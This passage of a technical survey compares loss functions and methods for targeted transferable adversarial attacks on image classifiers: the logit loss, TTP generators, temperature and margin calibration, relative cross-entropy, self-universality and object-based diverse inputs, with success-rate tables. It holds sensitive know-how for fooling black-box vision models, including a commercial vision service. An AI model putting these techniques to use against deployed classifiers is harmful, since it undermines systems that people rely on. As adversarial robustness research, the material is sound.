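| 16 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

At a bound of 16, TTP does better than the logit attack with one source model but worse with four. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a generator trains on so many images that it can learn the target class well from one model, so it gains less from the other three. At a bound of 8, the logit attack leads in three columns and ties in the fourth. They attribute this to TTP drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, which need larger pixel changes.

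This comparison leaves out Inception-v3, the hardest of the four standard networks to attack. Zeng and colleagues included it, using ResNet-50 as the source. At a bound of 16, TTP succeeded on 39.8% of images and the logit loss on 11.6%. At a bound of 8, the rates were 5.7% and 2.8%. Their results on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 were close to those of Zhao and colleagues. The simple attack therefore matches the trained generator on some black-box models, but not on Inception-v3.

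Zeng and colleagues downloaded pretrained generators and do not mention retraining them for smaller bounds. TTP clips to the bound during training, so a generator trained at 16 and tested at 4 or 8 would be at a disadvantage. This may explain some of the logit loss's advantage at small bounds in their test.

Naseer and colleagues concluded that generators were far superior to attacks that optimise one image at a time. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, they reported success rates of 81.6% for their generator, TTP, and 19.4% for the older Poincaré-triplet attack. They ran the older attacks with default settings, which for Poincaré-triplet would mean 20 iterations. Zhao and colleagues later reached 54.7% with 300 iterations of the same attack. The two studies used different images and target classes, but much of the gap came from weak settings for the older attack.

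Using a generator takes less compute than the logit attack only when the attacker wants to push many thousands of images into the same class. Training one generator takes about two million gradient evaluations on the source model, since each of the 20 passes uses 50,000 images and an altered copy of each. The same number of evaluations would be enough to run 300-iteration logit attacks on about 6,700 images. Once trained, the generator perturbs each new image in a single forward pass.

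Zhao and colleagues compared FDA with the simple attacks only in their test without a perturbation bound, because FDA's code was not public. After 200 iterations with ResNet-50 as the source, FDA reached 65.8% on DenseNet-121 and 48.1% on VGG-16, lower than all three simple losses. The logit loss reached 84.1% on DenseNet-121, where Poincaré-triplet did better, and 74.2% on VGG-16, where Poincaré-triplet did worse.

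The setting has little practical use because the finished images do not have to resemble any original. But they contain visible traces of the target class, which suggests that a high target logit comes partly from features that different models share. Zhao and colleagues also used the logit loss to make a single perturbation that works on many images, an idea closely related to self-universality.

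## Margin-based losses and logit calibration

The C&W loss, the logit loss and cross-entropy with rescaled logits differ mainly in how they treat the classes that compete with the target. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the logit loss does better than the C&W loss, and cross-entropy with every logit divided by 5 does better than both. Weng and colleagues call such rescaling "logit calibration" and tested three versions of it, each for 300 iterations.

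### Which lead the loss increases

The logit loss raises the target's logit. The C&W loss, without its limit, raises the target's lead over its strongest competitor. Its gradient is −1 on the target logit, +1 on the strongest competitor's logit and 0 on every other. To raise the lead over all competitors, an attack can use their average logit instead of the highest, which spreads the same downward push evenly over all of them. If the target logit is 10 and the competitors are at 4 and 2, C&W pushes down only the 4, while using the average pushes down both equally.

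The soft margin from the analysis of cross-entropy connects these aims once it includes a temperature $T$:

$$m_T = z_t - T \log \sum_{i \neq t} e^{z_i / T}$$

When $T$ is close to 0, the term after the minus sign is almost exactly the strongest competitor's logit, so raising $m_T$ has the same effect as lowering the C&W loss. When $T$ is very large, the term is close to the competitors' average logit plus a constant, and the constant has no gradient. For two competitors with logits of 4 and 2, the term is 4.00 at $T = 0.1$ and 4.13 at $T = 1$. At $T = 100$ it is 72.3, of which 69.3 is the constant and 3.0 is the average. An attacker can therefore adjust $T$ to switch between raising the target logit relative to the strongest competitor and raising it relative to the competitors' average.

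### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Weng and colleagues' first calibration divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax and leaves cross-entropy otherwise unchanged:

$$\tilde{z}_i = \frac{z_i}{T}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i \neq t} \hat{p}_i \,(W_t - W_i)$$

$\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that softmax gives class $i$ after the logits are divided by $T$. This scaling comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the softened probabilities of a larger one. The scaled loss equals $\log(1 + e^{-m_T/T})$, so lowering it always raises the soft margin $m_T$.

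In the example with logits of 10, 4 and 2, a temperature of 5 turns the logits into 2, 0.8 and 0.4. The target probability falls from 0.997 to about 0.67, and the competitors' shares of the downward push change from 88% and 12% to 60% and 40%. Other temperatures give these values:

| Loss | Target probability | Share of the competitor at 4 | Share of the competitor at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | not used | 100% | 0% |
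| Cross-entropy, $T = 0.5$ | 0.99999 | 98% | 2% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 1$ | 0.997 | 88% | 12% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 5$ | 0.67 | 60% | 40% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 20$ | 0.41 | 52% | 48% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 50$ | 0.37 | 51% | 49% |

The gradient on the target logit is about 24 times larger at a temperature of $T = 5$ than at $T = 1$, even after dividing by $T$.

With 1,000 classes, the shares change much more. If a class's logit is 10 below the strongest competitor's, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increases its weight from about 1/22,000 of that competitor's weight to about 1/7.

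In the example with two features, upholstery and width, a temperature of 5 moves the features in the direction

$$(3, 1) - 0.6 \cdot (3, -1) - 0.4 \cdot (0, 0) = (1.2,\ 1.6)$$

Moving one unit in this direction raises the sofa logit by 2.6 and the armchair logit by 1.0, so the scaled loss widens sofa's lead over armchair by 1.6. The logit loss raises the sofa logit slightly more, by 3.16, but widens the lead by only 0.63.

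Weng and colleagues justify dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ with an argument about saturation. If cross-entropy stalls once the margin reaches some value $v$, scaled cross-entropy should stall only when the margin divided by $T$ reaches $v$, at an actual margin of $v \times T$. Ordinary cross-entropy stalled at a margin of around 10, so a temperature of 5 should allow about 50. In their runs on ResNet-50, the target logit and the margin kept rising throughout at temperatures of 5 and 20.

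A higher target logit on the source model did not always mean better transfer. In Weng and colleagues' runs, the target logit reached roughly 175 with the logit loss and 120 with a temperature of 5, judging by the plot scales in the journal version, but the temperature of 5 transferred better to DenseNet-121.

*Fuzziness-tuned* (2023) found that raising the temperature also increased the success rates of several momentum-based untargeted attacks, and attributed this to a steadier update direction.

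### Why a very high temperature resembles the logit loss

As $T$ grows, the differences between the scaled logits disappear and softmax gives each of the $N$ classes a probability of about $1/N$. The gradient on the features then becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} \approx -\frac{1}{T}\Big(W_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i W_i\Big)$$

Weng and colleagues assume that the weight vectors of all classes sum to approximately zero. If so, the average weight vector drops out and the gradient is about $-W_t / T$. This has the same direction as the logit loss's gradient, $-W_t$, and the factor $1/T$ does not affect the sign update.

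The three-class example doesn't meet this assumption, because its weight vectors average (2, 0). At a very high temperature, the attack therefore moves the features along (1, 1) rather than along the sofa vector, (3, 1).

Zhang, Benz and colleagues report near-zero logit sums on real networks in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, which supports the assumption. On ResNet-50, the sum averaged 0.01 and hardly varied between images, although the absolute values of the logits added up to about 1,830. The sum of the logits equals the summed weight vectors multiplied by the features, plus a constant. If the sum stays the same while the features change from image to image, the summed weight vectors must have almost no effect on it.

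Zhang and colleagues suggest that this balance comes from training with cross-entropy, whose gradients with respect to the logits always sum to zero. When they changed the loss so that the gradients no longer summed to zero, the sum of the logits drifted without limit and training failed to converge. The assumption might therefore fail for a network trained with a different loss.

Weng and colleagues checked the limit by running the attack at temperatures from 0.5 to 100. After 300 iterations, the targeted success rates were:

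| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$ | 19.5% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| $T = 1$ | 42.7% | 29.1% | 18.4% |
| $T = 2$ | 67.7% | 53.9% | 36.1% |
| $T = 5$ | 77.8% | 66.1% | 47.5% |
| $T = 10$ | 77.0% | 66.4% | 49.3% |
| $T = 20$ | 74.3% | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| $T = 50$ | 72.7% | 62.9% | 44.8% |
| $T = 100$ | 72.3% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 62.4% | 43.5% |

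At temperatures of 50 and 100, success rates stayed within 1.3 percentage points of those for the logit loss in all six pairings with ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 as the source. The logits on ResNet-50 also followed nearly the same curves as they did with the logit loss.

Success peaks at a temperature of 5 or 10, then declines towards the logit loss's success rate as the temperature rises further. The size of the gradient can't explain this decline, because the gradient fades less at higher temperatures, so its direction must matter. Some extra push against the logits of the strongest competing classes seems to help, although ordinary cross-entropy either pushes too hard or also suffers from its shrinking gradient.

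### Relative cross-entropy

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a loss that equals the high-temperature limit exactly. Their relative cross-entropy (RCE) subtracts the average cross-entropy over all $K$ classes from the cross-entropy of one class. They designed it for untargeted attacks, but it also works for a target class $t$:

$$L_{RCE} = J(x, t) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(x, k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k - z_t$$

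The second form follows because every cross-entropy term contains the same logarithm of a sum, which cancels and leaves the average logit minus the target logit. If the logits sum to zero, the average is zero and RCE is identical to the logit loss. Unlike Weng and colleagues' limit argument, RCE removes the softmax without assuming that the logits sum to zero.

Zhang and colleagues proved that cross-entropy approaches the C&W direction at very low temperatures and the RCE direction at very high ones. They tested this with untargeted attacks on a network they had full access to, measuring how far down the list of 1,000 classes each attack pushed the true class. The true class ended at an average rank of 77 at temperature 1/100, 753 at temperature 1, and 1,000 (last place) with RCE.

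The targeted transfer tests of RCE used 200 iterations, a perturbation bound of 16 and a step size of 4. With ResNet-50 as the source and all three additions, RCE succeeded on 70.2% of images on DenseNet-121, against 55.3% for the Poincaré-triplet loss and 38.2% for cross-entropy. The target class's average rank on DenseNet-121 was 4.5 with RCE and 22.2 with cross-entropy, so many of RCE's failures were probably near misses. RCE's results are close to those of the logit loss, as expected from the formula.

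With DenseNet-121 as the source, Zhang and colleagues also included C&W:

| Loss | Plain update to ResNet-50 | Plain update to VGG-16 | MI, TI and DI to ResNet-50 | MI, TI and DI to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Poincaré-triplet | 2.3% | 1.2% | 17.8% | 10.3% |
| C&W | 4.6% | 2.6% | 38.3% | 27.1% |
| RCE | 5.2% | 4.0% | 45.5% | 39.8% |

Gradient direction alone does not easily explain the C&W result. As the temperature falls to zero, the cross-entropy gradient approaches the direction of the C&W gradient, and Weng and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 made transfer much worse. If only direction mattered, C&W should therefore do worse than ordinary cross-entropy, but it did more than twice as well. The size of the gradient seems to matter despite the sign update, as in Zhao and colleagues' C&W runs.

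Momentum without normalisation can't be the whole reason, because C&W also did better with the plain update, which has no momentum. Rounding errors are a possible cause there, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Without random resizing, the attack can fit the source model so closely that, on some images, the margin may pass about 17, where the target probability rounds to exactly 1.

### Dividing by the gap between the top two logits

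The best temperature depends on the source model, and an attacker who can't see the black-box model has no direct way to find it. Weng and colleagues' second calibration sets the divisor automatically. At each iteration, it divides every logit by the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, $\hat{z}_1$ and $\hat{z}_2$:

$$\tilde{z}_i = \frac{z_i}{\hat{z}_1 - \hat{z}_2}$$

Once the target class has the highest logit, its scaled lead over the strongest competitor is exactly 1. The target probability then can't exceed $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, however large the unscaled lead becomes. This keeps the probability away from 1, where the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy fades.

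For a target logit of 10 and other logits of 4 and 2, dividing by the gap of 6 gives a target probability of 0.61, and the other two classes' shares of the remaining probability are 58% and 42%. If the target logit rises to 34, the gap becomes 30, the target probability is 0.58 and the shares are 52% and 48%. With a fixed temperature of 5, the target probability would be 0.996 and the shares would stay at 60% and 40%. Margin calibration thus acts like a temperature that rises as the attack succeeds, and its gradient direction moves closer to that of the logit loss.

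This works only if the attack treats the gap as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, which the formula doesn't show. Otherwise, raising the target logit also raises the divisor. With the same three logits, raising the target logit from 10 to 11 would increase the loss from 0.489 to 0.497, so minimizing the loss would push the target logit down. The method's good results suggest that the code keeps the gap fixed.

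Before the target class takes the lead, the divisor can be the gap between two other classes. If those classes are nearly tied, with a gap of 0.1, the division multiplies all logits by 10. The loss then pushes down the leading classes and has little effect on the rest, much like C&W. This might matter most for target classes that start far behind, and margin calibration is indeed weak on low-ranked classes.

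### Turning the features towards the target class

A target logit can rise either because the features point more closely in the direction of the target's weight vector or because all the features become larger. The third calibration divides the logit by the lengths of both vectors, so that only the angle between them counts. The constant $b_t$ is left out:

$$L_{cosine} = -\frac{W_t^T \phi}{\|W_t\|\,\|\phi\|}$$

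Weng and colleagues divided each logit by the lengths of the image's feature vector and the class's weight vector, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them. Face-recognition systems often use such angle-based classifiers. The division removes differences in the lengths of the classes' weight vectors, which would otherwise make some logits larger than others for the same angle. Because the scaled logits can't exceed 1, Weng and colleagues dropped cross-entropy and minimised the angle for the target class directly, using its negative cosine as the loss.

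Suppose the upholstery and width features are (2, 0). With weight vectors of (3, 1) for sofa and (3, −1) for armchair, both classes have a logit of 6. Doubling the features to (4, 0) raises both logits to 12. The logit loss falls, although sofa has gained no lead over armchair. The angle loss does not change, because the cosine between the features and the sofa weights stays at 0.95.

The gradient of the angle loss follows only the part of the target's weight vector perpendicular to the current features. At (2, 0), that part points towards greater width, which raises the sofa logit and lowers the armchair logit. The loss therefore separates two similar classes here without using the armchair's weights. At other feature positions, it could also raise a competitor's logit, because it has no term to prevent this.

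### Results after 300 iterations

Weng and colleagues averaged five runs on the standard 1,000 images, with MI, TI, DI, a bound of 16 and a step size of 2:

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 71.8% | 10.9% | 43.5% | 13.9% |
| $T = 5$ | 77.8% | 12.2% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| $T = 10$ | 77.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
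| Margin | 76.5% | 12.2% | 47.2% | 14.5% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 11.1% | 47.8% | 0.5% |
| $T = 5$ and angle | 82.4% | 13.1% | 61.9% | 2.3% |
| Margin and angle | 78.1% | 12.6% | 52.7% | 14.6% |

In transfers from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, each calibration alone raises the success rate by 5 to 6 percentage points over the logit loss, with no additional gradient evaluations. Combining a temperature of 5 with the angle loss raises it further, especially with DenseNet-121 as the source, where success on ResNet-50 rises from 43.5% to 61.9%.

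The advantage of a temperature of 5 is also larger in long runs. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, its success rate was 1.9 points higher than that of the logit loss at 20 iterations and 6.0 points higher at 300. The angle loss was faster, reaching 38.9% at 20 iterations compared with 31.4% for the logit loss. At 100 iterations it reached 72.5%, slightly more than the logit loss reached at 300.

VGG-16 is the main exception. With the angle loss, attacks from VGG-16 succeeded on at most 0.5% of images against any of the other three networks after 300 iterations. Weng and colleagues leave the cause to future work. A temperature of 5 also led to less success than the logit loss on DenseNet-121, though raising the temperature to 20 brought success back up to 13.8%.

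Weng and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 needs a higher temperature because it has fewer convolutional layers. The scale of its logits may also contribute, since larger logits weaken the effect of any fixed temperature. On clean images, Zhang and colleagues measured a logit standard deviation of 3.09 for VGG-16 and 2.45 for ResNet-50. By this measure, a temperature of 5 on VGG-16 corresponds to about 4 on ResNet-50, a difference too small to explain the failure on its own.

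On VGG-16, combining the angle loss with cross-entropy gave success rates on DenseNet-121 of 2.3% at a temperature of 5, 7.0% at 10 and 13.3% at 20. If the attack simply adds the two losses, their relative gradient sizes matter, because the update uses the sign of the summed gradient. At a temperature of 5, the cross-entropy gradient may shrink as the attack succeeds, which would leave the angle loss to determine most of the update. At 20, cross-entropy would influence the update for longer. This would explain why a higher temperature improves the combined loss, but not why the angle loss fails on VGG-16.

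Combining a temperature with margin calibration worked no better than using just one of them. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' gradients pointing in very similar directions. The choice of loss also made little difference on Google Cloud Vision. Out of 100 images attacked with all four networks as sources, the service returned the target label for 16 with the logit loss, 15 with a temperature of 5 and 12 with margin calibration.

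### Calibration in other attacks

The VGG-16 results change when the attack uses stronger random transformations. The object-based diverse input method (ODI) pastes the image onto randomly chosen three-dimensional objects, such as pillows and books, and shows them to the source model from different viewpoints. It normally uses the logit loss. Weng and colleagues replaced only the loss, ran the attack for 300 iterations and averaged the success rates over nine black-box models:

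| Source model | Logit | $T = 5$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.4% | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| VGG-16 | 37.7% | 41.9% | 41.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 42.6% | 45.0% | 45.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 16.9% | 17.7% | 16.3% |

With ODI, a temperature of 5 beats the logit loss even when VGG-16 is the source model, so the network alone did not cause the earlier failure. The best temperature seems to depend on the transformations as well. Against the two adversarially trained models in this test, none of the three losses achieved more than 1.7% success.

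Calibration made a larger difference to TTP, the attack that trains a generator for each target class. Weng and colleagues replaced its loss with cross-entropy, which needs no images of the target class, and kept the rest of the training procedure. With ResNet-50 as the source and a bound of 16, the average success rate over ten target classes and five networks was 83.12% for TTP with its original loss, 80.20% with ordinary cross-entropy and 91.98% with cross-entropy at a temperature of 5.

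These averages include ResNet-50 itself, on which all three generators succeeded at least 97% of the time. Over the other four networks, the averages are 79.7% for TTP, 76.0% for ordinary cross-entropy and 90.2% for scaled cross-entropy. Scaled cross-entropy also outperformed TTP when the researchers trained the generator on 50,000 paintings instead of ImageNet photographs, with a five-network average of 89.70% compared with 81.33%.

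The vanishing gradient may matter more for a generator than for an attack on a single image, because training a generator adds up the gradients from many images. With ordinary cross-entropy, images that already fool the source model contribute almost nothing, so training does little to strengthen their perturbations further. A higher temperature keeps these images contributing to the gradient. This is an inference from the loss, and Weng and colleagues did not measure each image's contribution.

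### Normalised logit calibration and later losses

The margin between the top two logits gives no information about the remaining classes. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), Weng, Luo and Li argue that earlier calibrations concentrated on the margin and neglected the standard deviation of the logits, which measures how widely they are spread. Their normalised calibration takes both into account.

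Margin calibration divides the logits by the gap between the top two, so the divisor doesn't depend on the lower logits. For example, it divides both (10, 4, 2) and (10, 4, −20) by 6. The competitors' shares of the push are then 58% and 42% in the first set, but 98% and 2% in the second, almost as uneven as with C&W. The standard deviations of the two sets are 3.4 and 13.0. Dividing the second set by 13.0 instead of 6 would give shares of 86% and 14%. A divisor that depends on the spread of the logits can therefore stop one competitor from taking nearly all of the push.

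Later papers often treat calibration only as a remedy for the vanishing gradient. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes margin calibration as a way to soften cross-entropy and stabilise the optimisation. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) distinguishes the vanishing gradient from a "restoring effect", which other losses counter by pushing the image away from its original class or from all high-confidence classes. Calibration partly addresses both problems. At a temperature of 5, the calibrated loss still pushes noticeably against the original class when that class is well behind the strongest competitor, whereas ordinary cross-entropy barely does.

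*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) proposed a "balanced" version of the logit loss and an adaptive optimisation scheme. The paper reported that they worked with most attack frameworks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

A more recent comparison at equal iteration budgets found no benefit from calibration. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50 for 300 iterations and averaged their success over 13 test models, including ResNet-50 itself and five defences. The logit loss averaged 14.8% and logit calibration 14.5%. The benchmark describes all three calibrations but reports only one result, so it is unclear which calibration was tested.

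The benchmark's settings differ from those of Weng and colleagues in ways that could hide an advantage. By default, it combined new losses with momentum alone, without random resizing. Both losses also did unusually badly on the source model, where the logit loss succeeded on only 57.2% of images and calibration on 56.5%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, RCE succeeded on 98.9% of images on the same type of network. The benchmark recommends newer ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation, which are harder to attack. If its own tests used these weights, they could partly explain the low success rates. The result still shows that the gain of 5 to 6 points does not carry over to every setup.

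In the same benchmark, clean feature mixup (CFM) averaged 37.7%, far more than either loss. Inside the source model, CFM randomly mixes the features of unmodified images into those of the attacked image, so the perturbation has to work despite this interference. On VGG-16, CFM succeeded on 54.2% of images, compared with 22.8% for the logit loss and 21.9% for calibration. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) extends CFM by optimising the changes to the features and still uses the plain logit loss.

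## Self-universality: perturbations that work across regions of one image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that fools a classifier on many images. A targeted one makes the classifier predict the target class on almost any photograph. Ordinary transfer attacks fit each perturbation to one image, so it doesn't have to work on others.

A self-universal perturbation works on both a whole image and different regions of it. If a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, the same perturbation should make the classifier output the target class when added to the full scene, an enlarged patch of grass or an enlarged ear. An attacker can optimise for this with a single photograph, whereas a universal perturbation usually requires thousands.

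Self-universality concerns what happens when the picture changes and the perturbation stays the same. Ordinary input augmentation changes both together. DI, for example, resizes and pads the image after the attack has added the perturbation.

### Universal perturbations from a grey image

Zhao and colleagues made targeted universal perturbations without using any photographs. They ran their usual attack for 300 iterations with a bound of 16, but started from a plain grey image with every pixel at half its maximum value. A grey image contains no object, so the perturbation has to supply all the evidence for the target class. They made one perturbation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, added each one to all 1,000 test images and averaged the success rates:

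| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20.1% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.6% | 4.7% |

The logit loss did better on every network, and its perturbations looked more like the target class. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for an earlier claim that a universal perturbation contains the dominant features and the photograph it is added to acts like noise.

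These rates seem to have been measured on the same network that produced each perturbation, so they reflect transfer between images, which doesn't always go together with transfer between networks. VGG-16 produced by far the most universal perturbations but is a much weaker source model than ResNet-50.

Training on many photographs doesn't guarantee transfer between networks either. The dominant feature attack (DFA) optimises one perturbation per target class over a large set of images. Peng and colleagues tested it in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* with 50,000 training images, ResNet-50 as the source and ten target classes. Its success rate averaged 14.4% across five convolutional networks. An attack on one image at a time averaged 2.5% with momentum and smoothing alone, and 71.3% when it also used ODI, a random transformation that shows the image on three-dimensional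 objects.

### The evidence that universality helps transfer

Wei, Chen and colleagues based their attack, in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, on the observation that more universal perturbations transfer better to a chosen class. They compared two attacks on DenseNet-121, both with cross-entropy: the plain update and the update with MI, TI and DI. For the perturbation $\delta^m$ that an attack made from image $x^m$, they counted the other images on which it also produced the target class:

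$$U(\delta^m) = \sum_{j \neq m} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x^j + \delta^m) = y_t\right]$$

Here $f$ gives the class that DenseNet-121 predicts, and the bracket is 1 if that class is the target and 0 otherwise. For every image, the attack with all three additions produced a more universal perturbation than the plain update. This attack also transfers much better, so Wei and colleagues conclude that universality and targeted transfer are positively correlated.

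They then compared the network's intermediate features for images that a perturbation had pushed into the target class. The perturbation made these features more alike across images, and the effect was stronger with the three additions. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the perturbation brings its own features of the target class, which dominate those of the photograph. By contrast, a perturbation that makes one particular dog's ear look like an armrest would fail on a photograph without such an ear.

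The comparison is weak evidence that universality causes transfer, because it involves only two attacks and random resizing could improve universality and transfer independently. A better test would be to generate many perturbations with the same attack and check whether the more universal ones also transfer more often.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, provide broader evidence for a related property. They made targeted perturbations with 12 attacks under 40 settings, then rotated, scaled or otherwise transformed the finished images. For each attack, they measured how much probability the source model still assigned to the target class. For most geometric transformations, this probability correlated well with success on 14 black-box models. Perturbations that survive such transformations on the source model therefore tend to transfer, at least when comparing attacks. But the tests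 transformed the perturbation along with the image, so they measure robustness to augmentation more than universality across backgrounds.

### The self-universality attack step by step

Each iteration of the self-universality attack (SU) has five steps:

1. Cut a random region covering 10% of the clean image's area and enlarge it to the size of the whole image. For a 299-pixel image, the region is about 95 pixels on each side.
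2. Add the current perturbation, at its original size, to both the whole image and the enlarged region.
3. Apply random resizing and padding to each of the two perturbed images, then run both through the source model.
4. Add their two classification losses and subtract a small reward for similar intermediate features.
5. Update the perturbation as usual, with smoothing, momentum and clipping.

Writing $c$ for the enlarged region and leaving out random resizing, the gradient is

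$$\nabla_\delta \Big[ J(x+\delta,\, y_t) + J(c+\delta,\, y_t) - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{CS}\big(F(x+\delta),\, F(c+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

$F$ stands for the source model's features at a chosen intermediate layer, CS is cosine similarity, and $\lambda$ weights the similarity reward. The two $J$ terms push both images towards the target class. The similarity term only rewards the two images for having similar features, and doesn't use the target class.

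A small example shows why similar features can indicate dominance. Suppose the whole image has features (1, 0) and the enlarged region has features (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. A weak perturbation that adds (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a similarity of 0.80. A stronger one that adds (5, 5) gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), with a similarity of 0.98. The more the perturbation contributes, the less the difference between the two pictures matters. (In a real network, the features of the picture and the perturbation don't simply add up.)

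Wei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and took the features from the third of four candidate layers, which for ResNet-50 is the output of the third block. Features from this layer worked better than shallower ones, which mostly capture edges, and better than the deepest ones, which depend more on the source model's classification task. Small regions also worked better than large ones, presumably because they differ more from the whole image.

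The location of the region mattered less. With DenseNet-121 as the source, cross-entropy and 300 iterations, targeted success on ResNet-50 was 33.0% with regions from the centre, 33.6% with regions from the corners and 39.4% with regions from anywhere. The photograph's main object is more likely to be in the centre, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on it. But when the researchers replaced the region with random noise, success fell to 3.1%, compared with 18.4% for the attack without SU. They attribute this to poor convergence. So a different background isn't enough by itself, and it may have to resemble a photograph.

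### Results at 300 iterations

Wei and colleagues used the standard benchmark settings with all three additions. Their results, averaged over three runs, include these pairings:

| Source model | Black-box model | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with SU | Logit loss | Logit loss with SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 44.3% | 54.2% | 71.8% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 29.4% | 45.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
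| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 4.1% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 39.4% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 10.6% | 32.4% | 38.1% | 45.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 3.2% | 10.8% | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 13.7% | 16.1% |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 7.4% |

Over all 12 pairings, SU raised the average from 9.8% to 17.4% with cross-entropy and from 22.6% to 25.6% with the logit loss. Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss helped more than adding SU to cross-entropy and required no extra computation.

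SU improves transfer only in long runs. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with cross-entropy, it reduced the success rate from 27.1% to 6.2% at 20 iterations and from 39.7% to 27.8% at 100, and increased it only at 300. With the logit loss, SU reduced success at 20 iterations, made little difference at 100 and increased it at 300. A test with the short runs common before 2020 would have made SU look harmful.

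Attacking three source models together gave a similar pattern. Averaged over the four choices of held-out network, SU raised success from 38.5% to 54.5% with cross-entropy and from 65.9% to 69.2% with the logit loss.

### Why the logit loss gains less

Wei and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the limited range of the similarity term, which the unbounded logit loss can outweigh. With a weight of 0.001, raising the similarity from its lowest value to its highest lowers the total loss by 0.002, while raising the target logit by one unit lowers it by 1.

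The gradients matter more than these values. Once cross-entropy's gradient on the target logit has fallen to about 0.001, the same size as $\lambda$, the similarity term can influence the signs of the update. With the logit loss, whose gradient stays at 1, the similarity term may never have much influence. This comparison is rough because it ignores how strongly the pixels affect the target logit and the similarity.

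Although similarity is bounded, a larger $\lambda$ would give the similarity term more influence. Wei and colleagues chose $\lambda$ in tests with cross-entropy and used the same value with the logit loss. Retuning $\lambda$ for the logit loss might have increased the gain.

In their component test with cross-entropy, adding only the enlarged region and its classification loss raised the average success rate from 9.8% to 10.9%. Also rewarding similar features raised it to 15.6%. (The main results average 17.4%, so the component test may have used slightly different settings.) If the similarity term does little with the logit loss, most of the gain there should come from the enlarged region, but the component test didn't include that loss.

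Part of SU's benefit with cross-entropy may come from preventing vanishing gradients rather than from universality. Wei and colleagues count it as an advantage that SU kept the gradient from vanishing during the run. The enlarged region is a second image that is harder to push into the target class, and the similarity term still has a gradient after cross-entropy has saturated. The logit loss doesn't saturate, so it has less to gain from the enlarged region or the similarity term. Adding the similarity term to cross-entropy with a higher temperature would show how much of the term's benefit remains without saturation.

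### Cost and comparison with object-based diverse inputs

SU runs both the whole image and a region of it through the source model in each iteration. A 300-iteration run therefore takes 600 gradient evaluations, twice as many as the attack without SU.

ODI uses its extra computation for a more elaborate transformation. Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, started from the observation that people can recognise a picture printed on a mug or a cushion. At each iteration, their attack picks a package, a pillow or a book, gives it a random colour and places the perturbed image on its surface. It then draws the object with random lighting, camera angles, camera distance and background. This drawing step is differentiable, so the attack can trace the gradient back to the pixels of the flat image.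 The objects are used only during the attack.

Byun and colleagues also tested resized diverse inputs (RDI), a small variation on DI. RDI enlarges and pads the image as DI does, then shrinks the result back to the original size, and it does this at every step instead of with a certain probability. The following results are for attacks from ResNet-50 with momentum, smoothing, the logit loss and 300 iterations:

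| Attack | Tested by | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | Wei and colleagues | 71.8% | 62.8% | 9.6% |
| DI with SU | Wei and colleagues | 75.5% | 66.9% | 11.6% |
| DI | Byun and colleagues | 71.4% | 62.2% | 10.5% |
| RDI | Byun and colleagues | 82.9% | 67.8% | 32.4% |
| ODI | Byun and colleagues | 86.8% | 76.8% | 67.4% |

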